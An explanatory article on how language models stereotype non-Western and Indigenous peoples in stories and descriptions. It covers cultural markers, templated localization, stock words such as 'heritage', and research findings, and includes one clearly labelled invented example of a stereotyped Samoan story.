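# Cultural stereotyping and the "diversity reflex" in AI-generated text about non-Western and Indigenous peoples

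## What the pattern looks like and the terms needed to describe it

A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue text, and usually undergoes further training to follow instructions. People use such models to write stories, game dialogue, travel advice and personas for product research, and some of that writing concerns peoples outside the West. When models write about these peoples, they tend to present culture as a set of props, mix the customs of unrelated peoples, and use a few warm words such as "community" and "heritage" in place of specific details. Cultural stereotyping is the general name for the problem. "Diversity reflex" is a looser name for one part of it, the habit of adding signs of cultural difference that nobody asked for.

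The following invented passage imitates what a model might write if a user asked for a story about a village on Savai'i, the largest island of Samoa.

> On the island of Savai'i, where the ocean whispers its ancient songs, Sina wrapped a siapo cloth around her shoulders and ran to the meeting house. The storm had wrecked the fishing boat, and nobody knew what to do. Old Tavita sat waiting beneath the totem pole, his eyes as deep as the lagoon. "The sea does not belong to us," he said. "We belong to the sea." Sina understood. That night the whole community came together to honour the traditions of their ancestors, and by morning the boat was whole again.

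Siapo is real Samoan barkcloth, but it has no role in the plot. Sina could wear a raincoat instead and no later sentence would have to change. The cloth is a cultural marker, meaning a name, place, food, garment, ritual or object that signals a particular culture to the reader. Samoans do not carve totem poles, which come from the Haida, the Tlingit and other peoples of the north-west coast of North America. The sentence about the community and its ancestors is a stock phrase. It would suit a village anywhere, and it leaves out details such as who cooked, who argued and who brought the timber. Tavita is an idealised elder, with no trade, no family and no opinion about boats, only a maxim. The maxim takes the place of a plot, so the boat gets mended without anyone in the passage mending it.

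The story could be moved to the Andes by replacing the siapo with a poncho and the boat with a terrace wall, and nothing else would need to change. Templated localization adapts a story to a culture in this way, changing its markers while keeping the same plot, values and themes. Holistic localization changes those too. A holistic version of the boat story might be about an argument in the *fono*, the village council of family chiefs, over whether a cousin's wages from Auckland should pay for a new hull.

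### The diversity reflex

A model shows the diversity reflex when it adds signs of cultural difference or variety that the user did not request and the setting does not call for. This definition describes a behaviour and leaves its cause open, although the word "reflex" suggests one. The phrase is an informal label, and its origin is unclear. Researchers use other names for the behaviour, including "exoticism" and "algorithmic othering". The label also covers two behaviours that have little in common.

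One tendency is to exaggerate how different the described people are. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 people in the United States, 22 of them American Indian or Alaska Native, six open questions, such as what their average day is like. They then had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5) answer the same questions as people with matching profiles, and looked for the words that distinguished each group's answers from those of White people. These words included "ancestor", "land", "elders" and "wisdom" for the AI-generated American Indian characters, and "learn", "helping", "business" and "festival" for the real American Indian respondents.

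The prompts named a race and the survey questions did not, which surely explains some of the gap between the models' answers and the human ones. It does not explain why the answers for White characters, whose prompts also named a race, featured "hiking", "town" and "husband" as well as "white". Race also remained the main theme of the answers when the prompt added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

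Linguists call this asymmetry markedness, which means treating one group as the default that needs no description and others as departures that must carry a label. A related habit, homogeneity bias, means describing the members of one group as more alike than the members of another. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found an instance in the same experiment when they scored how widely the answers within each group varied in meaning. When the prompt gave race alone, the models' White characters scored 1.68 and their American Indian characters 1.10. The human answers scored 1.92 for White respondents and 1.91 for American Indian respondents, so real American Indian respondents differed from one another about as much as White respondents did.

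The other behaviour is to add people or things from other groups to a scene. It can look like the opposite of exaggerated difference, because it makes the people described less distinctive instead of more so. The best-known case is Google's Gemini app. Google stopped it from generating images of people in February 2024, after complaints about inaccurate historical scenes. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players may well want a range, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". OpenAI had pursued the same aim with hidden instructions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It wrote instructions for ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E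 3 that called for diversity, and refined them over time.

Both companies were reacting to a real fault. Baum and Villasenor (2024) pointed out in *Rendering misrepresentation* that image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes, and that some of the attempted repairs put diversity where it did not belong. A written equivalent would be a story set in Savai'i in 1750 with a Korean herbalist and a Peruvian weaver among the villagers. The Gemini case shows that a provider's own tuning can produce unrequested variety, but it is old and involved images, so it is not evidence that today's text models do the same. The totem pole in the invented passage could come from a push towards variety or from confusion about which peoples carve what, which is a good reason to leave the cause out of the definition.

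### Stereotype, factual error, conflation and erasure

People who complain that a model "got the culture wrong" may mean several things. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in particular places. They asked 24 people at an Indian academic institution, most of them in their twenties, to mark whatever misrepresented their own region or culture. The comments fell into seven categories, ranging from cultural inaccuracies and clichés to bad spelling and faulty logic.

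A stereotype is a fixed, simplified picture of a group, applied as if it fitted every member. In one of the stories, filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household", but a participant replied that many people there prefer tea. A factual error is a statement that is false regardless of anyone's view of the culture. For example, a character in Guntur, a city in Andhra Pradesh, visits a market that does not exist. Cultural conflation attributes one people's custom, object or belief to another. A wedding story included the Kashi Yatra, a rite in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life, but a participant from the culture the story was supposed to portray said that their culture has no such rite. Image generators make the same mistake with Indigenous peoples. *How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) describes a generated image of an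 elderly First Nations man from Australia in a traditional Papuan headdress.

Erasure is harder to catch because it consists in leaving a culture out or reducing it to a single dimension. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) gave PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model, requests of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and counted the places in 280 answers. None named a city in Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia, though asking for a city puts small islands at a disadvantage. None named a city in western, eastern or central Africa either, and those regions have many large cities. Southern Asia appeared mainly when the user asked for a spiritual journey, which is an example of erasure by reduction.

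The distinctions matter because each fault needs a different check. A reader can find the missing market in Guntur with an atlas or an encyclopedia. Recognizing a borrowed rite takes someone who knows which people it belongs to. No single PaLM 2 answer was wrong to recommend Paris, and the absence of the Pacific became apparent only because someone counted hundreds of answers.

Stereotypes are the hardest to catch by fact-checking, because a text can be stereotyped even when every detail is accurate. Bhagat and colleagues report a story set in Amritsar, in the north Indian state of Punjab, whose characters sit down to *rajma chawal* (kidney beans with rice) and *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens) with flatbread. Punjabis eat all of these dishes, but not usually at one meal, and a participant from the region recognised the menu as a list of what outsiders associate with Punjab. In another story,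 a schoolchild in Kerala belongs to the school's Kathakali group. Kathakali is a dance form from Kerala, but it is too specialised for casual performance at school. One reader said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

The same is true of the story of Sina and the boat. Without the totem pole, it would contain little that a fact-checker could object to, since Samoans make siapo, villages have meeting houses, and old men do talk about the sea. But it would still be a stereotype, because it includes only what a stranger would expect to happen on Savai'i after a storm. One such story is fairly harmless. It becomes a problem when a model writes it nearly every time, and correcting facts, though useful, will not solve that problem.

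### How a model comes to write as it does

Four things shape a model's story. The first is pretraining, in which the developer runs billions of documents through the model and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. These documents leave out whatever nobody wrote down, which affects Indigenous peoples in particular. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) notes that many Indigenous traditions pass between generations by word of mouth, and that communities deliberately keep some knowledge private. The second is further training, first on example answers and then through preference tuning, which makes the model favour answers that human or automated raters score highly. The third is the user's prompt, in which a single word, such as "Samoan", can change the whole story. The fourth is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that accompanies every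 request and that the user normally never sees. Some services also use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages in chosen documents and gives them to the model before it writes.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model simply writes what appeared most often in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno sent bare requests such as "Write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, all available in April 2026, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse". More than half contained a lighthouse.

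The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text. Even among the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's later training data, only 3.8% contained any of them, though the share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A small amount of late material can apparently outweigh much more early material, so words that a model uses constantly are not necessarily common on the web. The prompts were in English and named no culture, so the finding concerns how models settle on a story, not how they portray any people.

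### An older human habit

The stereotypes all predate computers. The noble savage is the stereotype of Indigenous people as simple, morally pure and in harmony with nature. Its English name goes back to a John Dryden play from the early 1670s. A century later, the French navigator Louis-Antoine de Bougainville described Tahiti as a kind of paradise, and the stereotype has been applied to Pacific peoples ever since. Because it is flattering, people are slow to recognise it as a stereotype. The portrayal of Tavita is meant as a compliment, but it rules out giving him an outboard motor. The stereotype also appears in AI output. Given the prompt "Indigenous Australians", an early version of the image generator Midjourney produced what looked to McMullan and Stasiuk like African tribespeople, an amalgam of the noble savage.

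Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) described a related habit on a larger scale. Said argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had portrayed "the Orient" as a single, unchanging, sensual and irrational object against which Europe could define itself. He also argued that they relied on one another's books more than on the places themselves. Critics such as the historian Bernard Lewis replied that Said had chosen his evidence selectively and neglected much of the scholarship, especially the German work. Whether or not Said was right about the scholars, his point about books applies almost by construction to a language model, whose information about a place such as Samoa comes from what people have written.

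In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian observed that anthropologists share months of ordinary life with the people they study and then write about them as if they lived in an earlier age. He called this the denial of coevalness because it denies that both parties live at the same time. One of the GPT-4 stories that Bhagat and colleagues showed to their participants described the economy of Kathmandu, the capital of Nepal, as thriving on barter, with apples traded for grain and wool for spices. One participant asked, "Is this story set in the Middle Ages?"

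However, the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected with prompts that mentioned no culture were full of clockmakers, bakers, fishermen and lighthouse keepers, and they describe the setting as idyllic and pre-modern. A story set in a timeless village on Savai'i may therefore partly reflect a model's general tendency to write about timeless villages. To show that a model places Samoans in particular in the past, researchers would have to compare its Samoan stories with the ones it writes when the prompt doesn't mention Samoa.

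In "How to Write About Africa", published by Granta in 2005, the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina presented this whole set of stereotypes as mock instructions. He tells writers to treat Africa as one country, keep their descriptions "romantic and evocative and unparticular", and include an Ancient Wise Man from a noble tribe who is "close to the Earth". African characters should be colourful and larger than life but empty inside, without conflicts, depth or quirks. Wainaina also lists subjects to avoid, starting with ordinary domestic scenes and including people who "struggle to educate their kids, or just make do in mundane circumstances". These rules would exclude most of what the American Indian respondents in the persona experiment said about themselves.

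## Cultural markers inserted into one standard plot

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates templated localization with a short story about honesty. A boy named Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, notices that the cashier gave him too much change, and goes back to return it. Replacing Mark with Biren, Chicago with Bangalore, baseball with cricket and the sandwich with a samosa makes it an Indian story with the same sentences. The paper's example of holistic localization keeps little besides the topic. Biren is now a driver in Mumbai, where a short trip has just taken him 45 minutes. He is tired and almost home when he finds a passenger's bag, but he turns round anyway. The traffic makes it harder to be honest in this version, so Mumbai affects the plot, whereas Bangalore is only a place name in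 the templated version.

### Looking for the template

To find out which kind of localization models produce, Bhatt and colleagues used the prompt "Write a children's story about [topic] for a/an [nationality] kid in English" with 193 nationalities and 125 topics. They took 35 topics from earlier work and derived the other 90 from research on how values differ between countries, such as the World Values Survey, which gave the models many chances to draw on local values. Five models, all old by now (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), wrote five stories for each combination, or 120,625 stories per model and about 600,000 in all.

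For each nationality, Bhatt and colleagues ranked every word in the stories by how strongly it went with that nationality. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often a word *w* and a nationality *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ p(*w*, *c*) / ( p(*w*) × p(*c*) ) ] / ( −log p(*w*, *c*) )

Here p(*w*, *c*) is the probability that a word picked at random from all the stories is *w* and comes from a story for nationality *c*, while p(*w*) and p(*c*) are the probabilities of each alone. A word scores zero if it is equally common in the stories for every nationality, and above zero, up to a maximum of one, if it is more common in the stories for *c* than in the rest. "The" should therefore score about zero for India, and the boy's name "Aarav" well above zero.

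They then trained a classifier to read a story and pick one of the 193 nationalities. On GPT-4o mini's original stories, its F1 score was 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. A high F1 score means that the classifier found most of the stories for each nationality and wrongly assigned few others to it. Next they replaced words with identical blanks, starting from the top of each nationality's ranking. After they had replaced the top 11%, the classifier did no better than guessing. The score fell more slowly when they replaced random words.

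A classifier could also fail because masking had turned the stories into noise, so the last step was to check whether the remaining text was alike. One measure was the longest run of words that two stories share. The other was the overlap between their four-word sequences, which is the number that appear in both stories divided by the number that appear in either. "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" share no four-word sequence, so their overlap is zero. If "cat", "dog", "table" and "floor" are masked, the two sentences are identical and the overlap is 100%.

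| Model | Vocabulary masked before the classifier fell to guessing | Overlap between nationalities, original stories | Overlap with markers masked | Overlap with random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 1.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.20% |

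For every model, masking the cultural markers increased the overlap between stories for different nationalities. Masking random words instead roughly halved the overlap, so the increase doesn't come merely from putting the same blank into every story. With the markers masked, stories on the same topic for two different nationalities overlapped 71% to 89% as much as two stories for the same nationality, depending on the model.

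The repeated phrases show the template more clearly than the percentages do. Stories for all 193 nationalities contained the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name such as Timmy, Liwei, Julien or Arjun. In stories for 58 nationalities, a child loved to play something, such as baseball for an American, cricket for an Indian or hockey for a Canadian. Stories for 163 nationalities included a school whose name varied in a similar way. The Canadian school was Maplewood, and a South Korean one was named after the hanbok, the traditional Korean dress.

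These results support a narrower conclusion than "the same story everywhere". The percentages in the first column refer to the combined vocabulary of all 193 nationalities, so the masked words probably make up a much larger share of the distinct words in any one country's stories. Bhatt and colleagues also trained the classifier only on unmasked stories, in which names and places reveal the nationality. A classifier trained on masked stories might have detected subtler clues, and some must remain, because masked stories for one nationality still resembled each other slightly more than they resembled the rest. The overlap between stories is also small in absolute terms, with two masked GPT-4o mini stories typically sharing about 2% of their four-word sequences.

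Shared wording is also an imperfect sign of a shared plot. Two writers can tell the same story without using any of the same phrases, so comparing plots requires reading the stories.

### The homecoming and the festival

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. In January 2025 they sent the model the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story", changing the adjective for each country or territory. They included the word "potential" because the model often summarised existing novels without it.

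In most of the American stories, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in a big city. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her about a problem, such as people leaving, a drought, or a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its pride in its heritage, and she decides to stay. In one Ghanaian story, the village elders are weary and the young people care only about smartphones and the city, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. The Norwegian heroine is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin. She meets a guardian spirit in the forest, learns that people and nature are out of balance, and often restores the balance by organising the village.

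GPT-4o mini gives the United States the same plot as Ghana, so the plot itself is not a stereotype of Africans. The cultural details differ more. American stories have small towns with railway stations and nothing supernatural, and 23 of the 50 have titles that begin with "The Last Train". European stories often have spirits, even though Norway, for example, is as Western as the United States. These details suggest that America is the default in GPT-4o mini's stories and that all other countries are to some degree exotic.

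The plot has almost no romance, and its characters do not develop. Society barely changes, except that the village becomes a "beacon" of hope or sustainability. Hardly anyone leaves home for good. Some protagonists in the Indian stories leave to get an education, but many of them come back. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales are almost the opposite. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going home.

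The plot also rarely includes conflicts that a festival could not settle. The Palestinian stories often use "stand" and "fight", but mostly in phrases such as "stand together" and "fight for justice", and the words "attack", "gun" and "kill" do not occur. In one of the most explicit stories, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp. The heroine organises meetings, the villagers paint murals, people around the world protest, and after some years a peace agreement lets everyone return. In the Israeli stories, the war is further in the background. In two of them, the threat to an olive grove comes from a developer who wants to build hotels. Exceptions include a Palestinian story in which soldiers with batons attack a group of young men and the heroine expects the struggle to go on.

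Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those for many other countries, finding little new after the first ten. The claim that the plot recurs throughout the collection thus rests on an experienced reader's judgement, supported by word counts, and not on a tally of all 11,800 plots. This collection and Bhatt and colleagues' are both organised by country, so neither can show how a model writes about the Sámi as opposed to Norwegians in general, or about Māori as opposed to New Zealanders in general.

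Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. It probably contributed, because a request for "a Ghanaian story" sounds like a request for something typical of Ghana, and writing about tradition is an easy way to provide that. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Bhatt and colleagues asked for children's stories on set topics, and Hamilton and Mimno's prompts for the lighthouse stories named no country, yet the stories in each collection still resembled one another.

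Models write the standard plot when the user doesn't supply another one, as in all three experiments, but some users do supply one. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a person who gave GPT-3.5 the characters' names and backstories, a forced marriage for them to prevent, and even the purchase of a scarf at a market. GPT-3.5 wrote a 679-word story that included almost every detail.

Asking for an existing plot by name is a less reliable way to get that plot. For *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers*, Refsum (2025) prompted ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude in Norwegian for a Norwegian folktale and collected 32 tellings. In the original, a young woman visits her suitor's house, sees him murder another woman, and later exposes him at a feast by telling what she saw as if it were a dream. Most of the tellings were made up when Refsum asked for the tale by its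 title. When she asked for a Norwegian version by the number folklorists use for this type of tale, the results resembled the Brothers Grimm's German version.

In every Norwegian variant, the suitor's house is beautiful. A woman of the time would have wanted to inspect her future home, and a fine house made the suitor look like a good match. The warning she hears on the way in adds to the dread. With two exceptions, the models made the house dark, dirty or derelict, as the Grimms did, so any reader can see that the man is dangerous. The Norwegian elements in the models' tellings were mostly props. DeepSeek added a list of "Norwegian features" to one of them, including cured meat and a barn. Norway has a famous national collection of folktales in print. The results would probably be worse for a people with few published tales, but Refsum did not test that.

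### Newer models

GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, and stronger models might tell more varied stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. They collected 44 prompts and people's responses from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and had each model write its own stories from the prompts. They then compared which of two stories was closer in narrative to a reference story on the same prompt. Two human annotators agreed on 86% of a sample of 100 comparisons. The large comparison used an automated method that breaks each story into themes, actions and outcomes. This method matched the human annotators' choices 82% of the time.

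When a person had written the reference story, a candidate by another person won only 30.8% of the time, because a model's story was usually closer to the reference. When a model had written the reference, a candidate by the same model won about 80% to 90% of the time for most models and 73.9% of the time for Kimi K2.5. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on an average narrative, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks the variety of human stories as a group. The finding shows that stories by models from early 2026 remain much more alike than people's stories. Because the prompts named no nationality, it does not show whether these models still write about homecomings and festivals.

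*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) addresses the question more directly and reports a milder result. Rathore asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions: the epic of the hero Pabuji from Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry, and Bengali folk tales. Rathore then converted the outputs and passages from English translations of the originals into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the outputs scored between 0.55 and 0.66 against the tradition named in the prompt and between 0.41 and 0.56 against the other two. Both models' outputs were closer to the named tradition in all three cases.

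The outputs for different traditions also resembled one another, with scores between 0.52 and 0.66, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation. That is hard to judge because Rathore does not give a corresponding score for the originals. The more encouraging result is also uncertain, since there were only 54 outputs and no significance tests. Rathore also acknowledges that names such as Pabuji and Marwar appear in the English prompts as well as in the originals. A model could therefore raise its score by repeating the right names, as templated localization would.

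### One image for a whole country

A model could also reuse one underlying idea across metaphors and change only its local expression. Chang, Qu and Li (2026) looked for this in Gemini 3 Flash in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked it to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no culture specified. They told it to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". They collected 20 answers for each combination of five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and the six settings, for a total of 600 metaphors.

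Chang and colleagues conclude that models often "re-skin" a dominant set of concepts with local expressions. Their evidence comes from metaphors generated with no culture specified. If these were neutral, they should be about as close in meaning to the American metaphors as to those for the other four countries. They were significantly closer to the American ones in six of 20 comparisons and to the other country's in two, with no significant difference in the other 12. For death, they were closer to the American metaphors than to those for China, India and Brazil, but for family they showed no lean towards America. So the model's default is sometimes American, but this does not establish that its Indian metaphors are American ideas expressed in Indian terms.

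The metaphors suggest a different problem, which is repetition. In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot shatters and the air inside it merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, so the metaphor draws on an Indian idea as well as an Indian object. Most of the Chinese metaphors for death describe a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old Chinese idiom. Any one of these metaphors would be a reasonable answer, but repeating the clay pot 17 times makes it look as though more than a billion Indians all think about death in the same way.

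The narrowing depends on the concept as well as the country. Naming India made the model's metaphors for death much less varied, even though the prompt warned against clichés. The average distance in meaning between two metaphors was 0.066, compared with 0.191 when the prompt specified no culture. For success, the distance for India was 0.221, and the images included stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and training in classical music.

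### Whether markers do harm in themselves

A user who asks for a story from Ghana presumably wants to recognise Ghana in it, and markers are the quickest way to do that. On this view, a fjord in a Norwegian story is not a fault. Sometimes a template is the right tool. A teacher who puts local names and coins into an arithmetic problem doesn't want the arithmetic to change, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that templated localization can be suitable when the aim is to keep the content and make it more relatable.

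Readers from the cultures concerned partly agree. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana) judged 199 illustrated stories that seven models had written about everyday life with diabetes. They highlighted the passages that influenced their judgement and labelled 86% of these passages as connected to their culture. They also complained when a story had too few markers. An AmaXhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

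But markers alone did not satisfy the participants either. In one story, a single Kikuyu name appeared among details from other cultures and felt "thrown in". Ochieng and colleagues call this forced insertion, and they call the lack of markers omission. Participants objected to both because they wanted markers that fitted the situation and the people in the story. Each prompt described a character through 28 attributes, such as religion, province and age, rather than by nationality alone. This detail was evidently not enough to prevent forced insertion, at least in these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

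The offensiveness scores that Bhatt and colleagues calculated also seem to favour the objection. They compared their markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities, and counted a word as a stereotype if at least one rater from the region had labelled it as one. Three raters scored each stereotype −1 for not offensive, 0 for neutral, or 1 to 5 for increasing offence, and their scores were averaged. A country's score is the average over its matching words. SeeGULL covers 156 of the 193 countries, and 61 of them had at least one match in GPT-4o mini's stories. In 42 of those 61, the average was zero or negative, so the stereotyped markers were mostly inoffensive by this measure.

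The other 19 countries had positive averages, and most are in the Global South, particularly in Africa and West Asia. Tunisia and Syria scored worst, at 3.67 each, followed by Serbia at 3.00. Bangladesh, El Salvador, Ecuador, Poland and Georgia all scored 2.67. The matching words included "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia.

These are ugly words to find among those that distinguish a country's stories, especially stories for children. Still, a country's average may depend on one or two words, and the scoring ignores how the story used them. "Violent" counts the same whether it describes a storm or a Syrian, and a beggar may appear because the story is about kindness. The ranking also varies by model. Rwanda has the highest score for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, and Yemen for Gemma 3, but neither is among the ten worst for GPT-4o mini. The regional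 pattern is more reliable than any single country's rank, because Bhatt and colleagues found similar patterns for the other models.

The reassuring figure of 42 out of 61 is just as fragile, because it concerns a tiny fraction of the markers. Even in Australia, which had the highest precision in GPT-4o mini's stories, fewer than 2% of the markers matched a stereotype, and in 95 of the 156 countries none did. The published examples from SeeGULL are mostly traits, such as "punctual" for Germans and "untidy" for Indians, whereas many of the markers in the stories are names, places, sports and objects. The measurement therefore mostly misses markers such as the hanbok, the cricket bat and the fjord.

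Many inoffensive markers would still give a foreign reader a false picture. "Vegetarian" is among the stereotypes that matched for India, but most Indians are not vegetarians. Freya, used as a heroine's name, is very rare in Norway today. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines", but Rettberg and Wigers note that deep forests of towering pines do not usually grow beside fjords. The section on borrowed details covers worse cases.

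Even accurate markers can mislead, because they make the rest of the story more believable. A reader who sees a fjord, a grandmother and an old family map may conclude that Norwegians like to tell stories about coming home and reviving the village. Norwegians who grew up with Askeladden can tell that something is wrong, but a child in Accra who asks a chatbot for a Norwegian story cannot. Researchers can be misled too, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that evaluations based on markers may overestimate a model's grasp of a culture. Including a fjord is a reasonable response to a request for a Norwegian story, but using a plot that GPT-4o mini would also have used for Ghana is not.

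## Stock words such as "community", "culture" and "tradition"

A cricket bat or a fjord is at least a particular thing, even when it has no part in the plot. Language models also lean on words such as "community", "culture", "heritage" and "tradition", which point to nothing in particular. An invented sentence about a ritual in a Samoan village might read:

> The community gathered for a traditional ceremony to honour their rich cultural heritage.

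The ritual could be the sharing of *'ava*, the Samoan name for kava, a drink from the root of a pepper plant. A more specific version might read:

> Before the chiefs began to argue about the boat, Tavita's nephew strained the 'ava in a wooden bowl, and an announcer called the chiefs to drink in order of rank.

A reader of the second version learns who prepared the 'ava, who drank it, when, and that it was drunk to open a meeting. The vague version omits all of this, along with the fact that some people serve, others drink, and the order matters. "Community" suggests that everyone took part on equal terms, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in a ceremony that displays rank.

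The vague sentence is safer for a writer who knows little about Samoa, because it can't be wrong. A Samoan could object to the specific one, perhaps because that village serves its chiefs in a different order.

### Heritage in bedtime stories

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) looked for such words in 5,531 English bedtime stories by three models, all old by now: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. One prompt was "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The others changed the child's gender, the parent's role, or the parent's label, which was one of 28 nationalities, six ethnic groups or six religions. The label described only the parent, so the model decided whether the parent's culture affected the story.

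Two annotators read 1,000 of the stories and listed the main character's attributes, such as "brave" or "curly blond hair", along with the setting and any signs of wealth or poverty. GPT-4o did the same for the remaining stories. On a scale where 100 means identical, the annotators' lists scored 84.5 for similarity to each other and 75.5 for similarity to GPT-4o's, so the automatic coding was usable but rougher.

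Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories for non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family "far more" than stories for Western children. They report the correlation between each word and each group as a percentage, rather than how much more often the word occurs. A word scores zero if it is equally common inside and outside the group, and 100% if it occurs in every story for that group and in no others.

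| Label for the parent | Words most strongly correlated with the main character |
|---|---|
| Jewish | heritage (48%), tradition (42%), family (30%) |
| African-American | heritage (38%), proud (34%), connected (28%) |
| Latino | oriented (27%), family (25%) |
| Middle-Eastern | wise (20%), generous (14%) |
| White | friendly (21%), helpful (16%) |
| African nationalities | wise (10%), clever (6%) |
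| Asian nationalities | pure (10%), gentle (7%) |
| European nationalities | friendly (7%) |

The 38% for "heritage" is a correlation, not the share of African-American characters described with the word. The design called for equal numbers of stories for the six ethnic groups. With equal numbers, the same figure could arise if the word described 17% of the African-American characters and nobody else, or if it described 50% of them and 11% of the others.

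The table also gives a reason to doubt the label "non-Western". "Heritage", "tradition" and "family" correlate most strongly with Jewish, African-American and Latino parents, many of whom live in the West. For the African and Asian nationalities, none of the three is among the six words with the highest correlations, and all the correlations are weak. The results fit markedness better than a division between Western and non-Western peoples, because the word "heritage" seems to accompany labels that single out a minority. The results don't cover Indigenous peoples, since none of the labels named one.

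The words in the stories show a similar pattern to those in the lists of attributes. "Ancestor" had a correlation of 43% with African-American parents, second only to the Ghanaian name Kofi. "Wisdom" and "land" were the words most typical of stories for parents from developing countries, compared with "Luna" and "forest" for parents from developed countries.

The stories for White parents were stereotyped too. Either GPT-4o or the annotators classified 74% of them as set somewhere magical or imaginary, and "forest" and "Lily" were the most typical words. But a magic forest gives a child somewhere to go. Everyone has ancestors, so mentioning them doesn't distinguish anyone, and a listener learns only that the story is about a child with a culture.

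These findings are all for English. A follow-up study, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), collected about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Swahili, from three small open models. Patterns in the English stories did not always hold in the other languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the differences between stories about boys and girls in English bore little resemblance to those in several other languages, while Qwen 3 8B was more consistent. The study's main comparisons concern gender and social class, so it remains unclear whether stories in Swahili mention heritage as often as English stories for Kenyan parents.

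### Culture in descriptions of cities

The travel questions to PaLM 2 were one of two experiments by Qadri and colleagues. In the other, they asked an even older Google model, PaLM, to describe 50 cities. They used five prompts, including "Can you describe" followed by the city's name and one that asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. Ten answers to each prompt for each city gave them 2,500 descriptions. Each description went to three professional raters in India, who marked the themes it contained, and the majority decided.

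The culture theme covered art, architecture, museums and language. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on it were in the Western world, and nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed for the economy theme, which covered business, growth and poverty. Seven of the ten highest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia, and only two of the ten lowest were.

One description of Luanda, the capital of Angola, gives the main industry (oil), the GDP per person and the average house price, though it also includes a festival. A description of Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, mentions the civil war in its second sentence. A description of Santiago, Chile, mentions a park with views and a cathedral with two towers.

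The raters found the culture theme in 21.4% of PaLM's descriptions of African cities and the economy theme in 20.0%, so the two were about equally common. However, the economy theme was more common for African cities than for cities on any other continent, and the culture theme was less common than for cities in Europe, North America and Latin America.

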